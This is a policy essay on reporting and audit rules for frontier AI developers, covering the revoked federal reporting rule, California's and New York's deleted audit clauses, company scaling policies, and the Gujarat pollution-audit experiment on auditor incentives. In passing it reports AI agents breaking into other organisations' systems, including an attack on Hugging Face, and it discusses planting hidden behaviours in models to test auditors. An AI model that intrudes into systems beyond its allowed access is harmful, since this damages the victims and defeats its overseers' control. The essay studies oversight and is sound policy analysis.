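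- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests they had run related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real events, or self-replication.

The duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations per second, enough to complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 12 days at its theoretical peak. Officials could therefore learn who was able to train such a model before anyone announced one.

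The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collected the first answers through a mandatory survey, which it issued on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024):

1. Every quarter, a company would tell the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months.
2. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
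3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one.
4. A company with no more such activity would confirm this for seven quarters in a row, after which it could stop.

No American law now requires advance notice of a large training run. The proposal counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, so a company could not have left out those later stages. But the bureau's required questions did not specifically cover training data or the scores of earlier checkpoints, though the bureau could have asked about them under a general heading for other information on safety and reliability. The public would not have seen any of the answers, because the law behind the rule made them confidential.

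AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as unfinished in a summary based on a mid-November 2024 copy. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The revocation took away officials' standing right to this information, but people outside the government can only infer how much officials lost in practice, because the survey answers are confidential and outsiders can't compare them with what officials learned later. In September 2024 the bureau believed that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so the order ended before it had covered many models, and most of the lost reports would have been about models that companies trained afterwards.

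Claude Mythos Preview is the closest example of an observed loss from dropping the reporting requirement. According to CIO Dive, Trump had called the requirement overly burdensome and harmful to innovation, but the arrival of Mythos made the White House reconsider the government's role in evaluating models. If Anthropic used more than 10^26 operations to train Mythos, the old order would have required it to report the results of its hacking tests. The change of policy suggests that officials wanted more information than they could count on getting. They may not have learned about Mythos late, though, because Anthropic could have told them voluntarily.

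On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before a model's broader release. CIO Dive reports that an earlier document had called for a review of up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers considered too long. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order does not require licensing or advance approval.

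Officials could learn more in one respect under the new order than under Executive Order 14110. The earlier order gave them the results of companies' own tests, while early access to a model under the new one could let officials run their own tests. But companies can choose whether to give them this access.

### The audit clauses in California and New York

California came close to requiring audits from 2026. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some fine-tuned versions of them. Before releasing such a model, or using it internally for anything except training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable mass casualties or similarly serious harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others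 to repeat them.

SB 1047 would also have required an independent audit every year from January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* describes an earlier set of amendments that would have started the audits in 2028. The auditor could have seen unredacted material where the work required it, the state's attorney general could have requested the full audit report, and the public would have received a redacted copy.

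Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 because he worried it would hold back the state's leading AI companies, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In his veto message he agreed that developers should have to adopt safety protocols, but objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". This is a slightly odd reason to reject the whole bill, because repeatable test records are what such an analysis would need.

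SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, went through a similar process. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added an annual audit that would start in 2030. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said companies would define their own safety protocols, publish them and have to follow them (Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025)). An auditor would have checked whether companies followed their protocols and whether the protocols were clear enough to judge that. The attorney general would have received only a high-level summary (the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025)), so officials would have learned less than under SB 1047.

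Lawmakers had removed the audit clause by 5 September. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists it first among the cuts made "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The analysis still listed two industry groups as opponents and three more as opposed unless lawmakers amended the bill further, but noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The bill became law on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

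New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with an audit clause and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed the audit clause and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

Nobody has observed the effects of these deletions, because no audit ever took place under any of the clauses. The deletion from SB 53 has done no harm so far, since the first audit was not due until 2030. The veto of SB 1047 probably did more harm, because the bill's first annual audits would have fallen in 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. An auditor might have found the weak isolation beforehand, but might equally have checked only the documents. Illinois is now the only state whose law requires such an audit, and companies do not have to commission one until 2028.

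### The early warning removed from SB 53

The July version of SB 53 included a clause that got less attention than the audit clause but would have been more useful for noticing a capability jump. The first time a model reached one of its developer's own thresholds for dangerous abilities would have counted as a critical safety incident. The developer would have had to tell the attorney general within 15 days, even if it didn't plan to release the model. By September, the bill contained neither clause.

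Lawmakers loosened three other parts of the bill that bear on what outsiders can learn:

| Subject | July 2025 version | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Publish the results, how much time and access the testers had, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could disclose | Publish a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Risks from internal use | Publish the company's assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state |
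| Theft of model weights, or loss of control of a model | Report any theft, and any loss of control that damages property or injures someone | Report either one only if it causes death or injury |

In three cases from 2026, companies disclosed information that these clauses might have required. OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and the company announced this the next day, so California would have learned nothing new from a 15-day deadline. OpenAI also disclosed voluntarily that Apollo Research had only three days with the model. The July version might have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face if the intrusion damaged property, but Hugging Face had already made the breach public.

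In each of these cases, the company or its victims chose to disclose what had happened. The deleted clause would matter most when a company crossed its own threshold and told nobody, which leaves no public evidence. The state might still learn of such a case later from a confidential summary of internal risks, but outsiders can't check how often these cases occur.

### A delay that the EU refused

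Companies also asked the European Union for more time to comply with Article 53 of the AI Act, which, among other duties, requires them to publish a training-data summary. The negotiators of the Digital Omnibus kept the August 2026 date in their agreement of 7 May 2026, according to *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* on the legal blog IP and Legal Filings.

Many training data summaries appeared only around the time the Commission could begin to impose fines. This is the closest available evidence of how a postponement would have affected publication. If the EU had postponed that date by a year, some companies would probably have published a year later. This is an inference, because no comparable group of companies had a later deadline for the same models.

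### Promises in company policies

Companies can loosen their own rules without legislative approval. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

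A reasonable argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the new condition is much harder for outsiders to check. Under the old pledge, they needed to know what the model could do and whether the safeguards were adequate. Now they also need to know how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends on other companies' unreleased models.

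Yet outsiders have probably learned more about Anthropic's models since the change. The new policy introduced periodic risk reports, and METR's reviews of them revealed disagreements about evidence and thresholds that might otherwise have stayed private. A company can weaken a promise about its conduct while disclosing more, so the two are worth judging separately.

Companies have also loosened their promises about how often to test by moving away from fixed multiples of effective compute. If a company's effective compute grew tenfold, OpenAI's rule of testing at every twofold increase implied three rounds of tests, while Anthropic's fourfold rule and Google DeepMind's sixfold goal each implied one. An auditor with the compute logs could have spotted missing rounds under these schedules, but when a company chooses its own test points, the auditor can only check that it tested at those points.

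The public has lost less than the auditor, because companies did not generally publish their effective compute and outsiders could not have done this count properly anyway. The change in the policies also does not show that companies test less often. Establishing that would require the dates of tests before and after the change.

### Arguments for lighter rules

Some critics of AI safety rules argue that too little is known yet about the risks to justify regulation, and that premature safeguards could hold back innovation. In response, California's July analysis cites the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts, which acknowledges that early measures may turn out to be unnecessary but warns that capabilities could leap suddenly before the evidence arrives. Although this uncertainty is a fair objection to banning a model, it is a poor objection to requiring reports,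 which are one of the main ways to get the missing evidence. Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

The Commerce Department estimated that its quarterly reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together. It thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. If 15 shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or eight working weeks for one person. Even at $300 an hour, the whole industry would pay $1.5 million a year. The estimate may be optimistic, and it covers the reporting but not the tests themselves, but it would have to be far too low before the cost mattered to companies of this size.

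Audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most basic kind would cost a company just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold about 0.1% of its annual revenue. Deeper audits cost several million dollars a year, so a company of that size would have better grounds to complain about them.

The objection that small firms would suffer is reasonable for rules that apply to everyone who modifies a model, but it is much weaker against the rules described here. SB 1047 applied only to very expensive models, and the SB 53 audit applied only to companies with revenue above $100 million. The Commerce Department concluded that its rule would not significantly affect small businesses.

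**There are not enough auditors.** People who commented on the state's draft policy report in 2025 pointed to an "immature third-party evaluation ecosystem" without agreed standards or reliable access to models. The frequent problems with access show they were right. The July version of SB 53 addressed the objection by delaying the audit requirement until 2030. Deleting the requirement makes the shortage harder to fix, because firms have little reason to train auditors if nobody has to hire them.

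The laws and bills mostly use redaction and confidentiality to keep companies from losing trade secrets. Even so, a government store of every leading company's training plans would be an obvious target for spies. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it, but proposed that companies email their notifications. Better security would deal with most of this problem while keeping the reports.

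In the summer of 2025, California's and New York's bills both required an annual audit. California removed its clause, and New York later removed its own when it aligned its law with California's. Conflict between state laws does not explain the loss of the audits, since the states could also have aligned their laws by keeping both clauses. The laws do conflict on other points. For example, the two states set different deadlines for reporting an incident, and a company that operates in both would prefer a single deadline. The federal government has also put pressure on states. Goodwin describes how the administration's AI Action Plan directed agencies to consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding AI funding.

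The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that voluntary schemes such as the White House Accord adapt faster than rules written in advance, which it warns risk "being overly prescriptive and harming innovation". It also likes that companies can choose an auditor without a government licence. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks a public promise, which would give the accord some force.

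The institute acknowledges that the accord would not bind a new company that had not signed it, that smaller companies had no part in writing the terms, and that the text does not define "robust" controls. It also objects that the accord sets no limits on how the government may respond, which is a problem for both companies and the public. A statute could settle all four points and, like SB 53, still leave the technical methods open.

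The vague training-data summaries give some support to the objection that paperwork does not make a model safe, because a company can fill in a form without disclosing much. The answer is to ask for records that someone can check. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without records made at the time and truly independent verification, "oversight begins too late". A dated test result meets this standard much better than a general description that the company writes at release.

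### Two training runs, with and without the records

Suppose a company trains model A, which has 600 billion parameters, on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, this takes 6 × (6 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP. Its next model, B, has the same size and design but trains on 32 trillion tokens, which takes 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP. The extra two trillion tokens come at the end of pretraining and consist of security reports and worked hacking exercises, most of them written by another AI model. The company tests both models on 200 hacking tasks. A solves 24 of them (12%) and B solves 82 (41%).

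| | Full reporting to an official | Public training-data summary alone |
|---|---|---|
| The run for model B | Known before it starts | Unknown until release |
| Training compute | Up by about 7% | Not given |
| Amount of text | 30 trillion tokens, then 32 trillion | "Over 10 trillion" for both models |
| The new data | Source, subject, amount and place in training | The model that wrote them, perhaps, but not the amount |
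| Hacking scores | 12%, then 41%, with the settings | Not given |

With full reporting, the official starts from a forecast. Compute has hardly grown, and the trend of earlier models suggests that B should solve between 10% and 20% of the tasks. The actual score of 41% is far above this, so the official asks the company for three checks:

1. The company searches B's training data and finds solutions to 20 of the tasks. B had solved 19 of these. On the remaining 180 it solves 63, or 35%.
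2. The company retests A on the same 180 tasks with B's newer tools. A now solves 27, or 15%. The fair comparison is therefore between 15% and 35%, a gain of 20 percentage points instead of 29.
3. The company tests two checkpoints of B under the same conditions. The one from just before the new data scores 16%, and the one from just after scores 33%.

The official can conclude that B's hacking ability really did jump, that contamination and better tools made the jump look bigger than it was, and that most of it appeared while the model was training on the new data. However, the gain may have come from the extra training rather than from the new data in particular. The company could settle this by training two small models, one with the new data and one with the same amount of ordinary text.

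Someone who read only the public summary would see a later collection date and perhaps a new source of synthetic data, but would have no reason to suspect a jump in scores. If the company also published the two headline scores, readers would know that something had changed, but might wrongly attribute all 29 points to a better model or to contamination.

Restoring every American requirement that lawmakers or presidents removed would not give the official all of these records. Under the federal rule, the official would have learned of the planned run and the test results, and SB 1047 would have made the tests repeatable. But none of the removed requirements expressly called for a record of the data mix or scores from earlier checkpoints, so the official would have learned that B was much better at hacking but might not have been able to find out why.

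They might also have learned it only after B was released. Suppose the company finishes its tests on 20 July and releases B on 10 September. Under the proposed quarterly rule, its next notification would be due on 15 October, and its answers to the bureau's questions might not arrive until mid-November. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, the company would have had to notify California by 4 August, more than five weeks before release, if the result crossed its own threshold.

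## What makes auditors report truthfully

Early notice of a jump in hacking ability helps officials only if the results they receive are accurate. An outside auditor can check the results, but in Illinois, the one state that will require audits of frontier developers, the developer will choose and pay the auditor. AI audits are too new for anyone to know how often auditors distort their findings under this arrangement. Other industries have used it for decades, and the best evidence of its effects comes from factories in western India.

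### The pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

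The system had strict rules, but each plant picked and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could ban an auditor who filed false reports and close a plant that filed no report. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated the work cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

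The sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
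3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

To rank the auditors, the researchers used a simple measure of error for each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

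They then averaged the errors, giving water and air equal weight. An auditor whose readings matched the repeat readings would score zero.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid centrally and rechecked |
|---|---|---|
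| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Average pollution afterwards | Comparison group | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run more cleanly that day, so some of the 29% may come from honest auditors who recorded less pollution than the colleges found later. But this does not easily explain the difference between 29% and 6%, because plants in both groups scheduled their audits in advance.

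The new system also changed how individual audit firms reported, not only which firms did the audits. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers compared each firm only with itself and still found that it reported higher pollution at the plants where it had been assigned.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits showed a modest fall in plants' emissions, of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so they had the most to lose from an accurate report.

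The new system cost an extra 21,000 rupees (about $420) per audit, not counting the repeat visits or what the plants spent on cutting pollution. The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings. If plants chose their own auditors, an auditor would still gain business from a reputation for leniency. And even an honest auditor would skip measurements if the fee were too low.

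Gujarat's old audit system resembles the rules American states are now writing for AI audits. California will register auditors and restrict their ties to clients, and Illinois bans fees that depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but they don't stop a company from choosing an auditor it expects to be lenient, or an auditor from being lenient to keep next year's contract. Gujarat already had certification, limits on repeat work and severe penalties, and more than a quarter of the readings were still false passes.

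### Conflicts of interest in finance

Credit ratings are in one way a closer match to AI audits, because a rating agency has to judge a risk rather than measure it with an instrument. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011. Griffin and Tang looked inside a single agency that rated CDOs, which are securities built from bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

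Agencies were not randomly assigned to companies, so other differences could explain part of these results. But the results suggest that the problem extends beyond cheap audits of small factories.

Auditors can also depend on a client for other work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the auditors of US public companies under an oversight board that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but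 lawmakers did not adopt this.

Companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. So although finance has long experience of supervising auditors, it offers much less evidence on what happens when someone other than the client picks them.

### Who pays AI evaluators

Most AI evaluators are small non-profits, and Brundage and colleagues say that philanthropy and payments from AI companies generally fund them. METR relies on donors. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

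An auditor funded by donations can still have ties to AI companies. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it gets free use of companies' products and works with their unreleased models, both of which give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Its office is in a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, which lets readers take them into account.

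Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to the old system in Gujarat, because Anthropic chose Accenture to provide its first embedded evaluators and pays it directly. Another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. This raises a similar concern to the Andersen case, although nobody has accused Accenture of softening a finding. Anthropic says that there is no settled system for funding evaluators yet, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

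Access can matter as much as money, because an evaluator can't do its job if developers stop showing it unreleased models, whoever pays its staff. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This is a second-hand account of unnamed people, quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, but Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a harsher critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that evaluators are in effect subordinates of the developers. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, so that argument goes too far as a general description, though it is more plausible for a small group with one or two clients.

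Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls evaluators "second-party" if they work under contract to the developer, and reserves "third-party" for researchers with no such contract. Most organisations that test unreleased models would be second parties by this definition, though news reports and laws usually call them third parties.

### Contracts and deadlines

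Evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts that they negotiate separately with each company. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders rarely see the terms, including what the evaluator may examine and publish. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, so it is unclear whether those testers may discuss their work.

A reader who finds no criticism in a report therefore can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing or could not publish what it found. Some evaluators have begun to deal with this by describing the conditions they worked under. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the confidential evidence behind its conclusions, including answers to more than two dozen questions and a version of Anthropic's report that contains five passages missing from the public one.

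Several organisations have also adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that covers working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, used it to disclose that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra but gave it four. The standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time it had. Nothing in this account suggests dishonesty, but an auditor with too little time can produce a reassuring report as easily as one with a conflict of interest.

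Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't yet judge who is right. If staff come to believe Balesni and Korbak, interviews will become less useful even if OpenAI is right.

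### A shortage of independent experts

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations dedicated to testing the most advanced models for safety had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR has fewer than 50. Money is arriving quickly, but training people takes longer, and an audit needs people with many different skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team should include a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check the work done in the missing role.

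The people with these skills have mostly worked at AI companies or alongside their staff. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. Koivula and Tlaie add that someone who leaves an AI company to become an assessor may still hold shares that they can't sell for some time, so an unfavourable report could reduce their own wealth. Others may hope for a job at the company they are assessing.

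A strict ban on auditors with past ties to AI developers would exclude many of the most capable people. Imposing waiting periods and requiring auditors to sell their shares seem a better compromise, although former employees with shares they cannot sell would have to stay out of some audits.

### What evaluators have asked for

In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards. According to Jefferson Public Radio, it asks leading AI companies to:

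- use evaluators who keep full editorial control of their findings;
- use evaluators who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest;
- give access to several evaluation groups, at the same level as the company's own safety staff.

The signatories have a stake in these requests, since evaluators would gain work and influence. But two of the requests would restrict evaluators as well as companies. The request for several groups to examine the same model is the closest to Gujarat's repeat readings, because an evaluator takes a greater risk by leaving something out when it knows others will check the same model. This would work less well if the company chose all the groups.

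Governments have asked for some of the same disclosures. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, proposes that evaluators at least state their purpose, methods, model settings, uncertainties and conflicts of interest. This would take little effort, but disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it.

### Proposed remedies

**Pooled funding.** Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators. She compares the current system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Brundage and colleagues list other sources of funding, including industry levies and business customers, but recommend none yet because there is so little evidence. They cite the Gujarat experiment as one of the few exceptions.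 It paid auditors from a common pool and also assigned them to companies. If a company could still choose its evaluator, the evaluator would have a reason to please it even if a fund paid.

**Payment by insurers.** An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so it should want an accurate report. Koivula and Tlaie explain that Germany's TÜV inspection bodies began in a similar way. After a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers. But insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude some AI risks from their policies, and an insurer has little reason to pay for an accurate estimate of a risk it doesn't cover.

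Assigning auditors at random would keep developers from shopping for a lenient one. But evaluators specialise, and a group that studies deception is the wrong choice to test a model's knowledge of viruses. Officials would have to draw from a separate list for each subject, and the draw would not be random if a list had only one name. For now, assignment by an official who knows the field may be the most that is feasible.

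**Licences.** The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress, relies on independent verification organisations. The idea comes from the non-profit Fathom, which helped draft the bill. Under Fathom's model, the government would license these organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would create a market for expertise outside the developers, who now employ most of the experts. Brundage and colleagues would add a body to audit the auditors, as accounting has. Certification alone did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, so this body's effect would depend largely on whether it repeated some of the auditors' work or only read their paperwork.

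**Legal mandates.** Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies have all the bargaining power and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations that commission an assessment only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to get support for deeper changes. The evidence from Gujarat partly supports him, because a mandate without checks led to a trade in cheap reports there. But audits were still compulsory under the new system and were far more accurate, which suggests that a mandate can work when combined with similar reforms.

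Evaluators embedded in the company would have more time and better access to staff. Chiodo objects that they would become friends with the people they have to criticise, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, but they would lose some of what they had learned and know more companies' secrets.

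### How far the evidence from Gujarat carries

The greatest difference between pollution audits and AI audits is that people agree on how to measure pollution but not dangerous capabilities. The auditor and the engineering college tested for the same substances at the same place with the same standard method, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence that one of them was wrong. Brundage and colleagues note that AI assessors use different threat models and scoring rules, and often don't state what would count as failing. Two honest assessors can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, which makes it hard to tie their pay to accuracy.

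The comparison works better for the parts of an AI audit that a second auditor could repeat, such as calculating the training compute from the logs, confirming the date of a test, or running the test on the same checkpoint with the same settings. It works poorly for judgments such as "the remaining risk is low".

AI evaluators also do fewer audits than Gujarat's audit teams, which could each cover 15 plants a year. If each audit had an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, a team that falsified all 15 would have a 96% chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.8^15). An AI evaluator that falsified all its audits of three models a year would have only a 49% chance. Repeat checks would have to cover most AI audits to deter false reports equally well. Losing one client also hurts an evaluator with three clients far more than an audit team with 15.

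Gujarat's rate of 29% false reports can't be assumed to apply to AI evaluations. Many of Gujarat's auditors sold reports for less than the measurements cost, while AI evaluators publish research and have reputations to protect. AI evaluators are more likely to soften their wording or leave out a doubtful result than to invent a score. The effect on plants' behaviour may not extend to AI companies either, because Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, while an AI company that gets a bad report under a voluntary scheme may face only embarrassment.

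Duflo and colleagues mention an idea that could partly make up for the lack of an agreed measure. In a 2012 theoretical paper, Rahman proposed that whoever hires a monitor should sometimes change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. An official could do this by occasionally giving evaluators a model in which researchers have planted a hidden behaviour, as Sheshadri and colleagues did to compare auditing tools. The official would then know the right answer, which nobody knows for a real new model. This would work only if evaluators could not tell the planted cases from ordinary work, which would be difficult to ensure if a company's newest model is easy to recognise. A missed behaviour could also mean incompetence instead of dishonesty, but an official deciding whose reports to trust needs to know about both.
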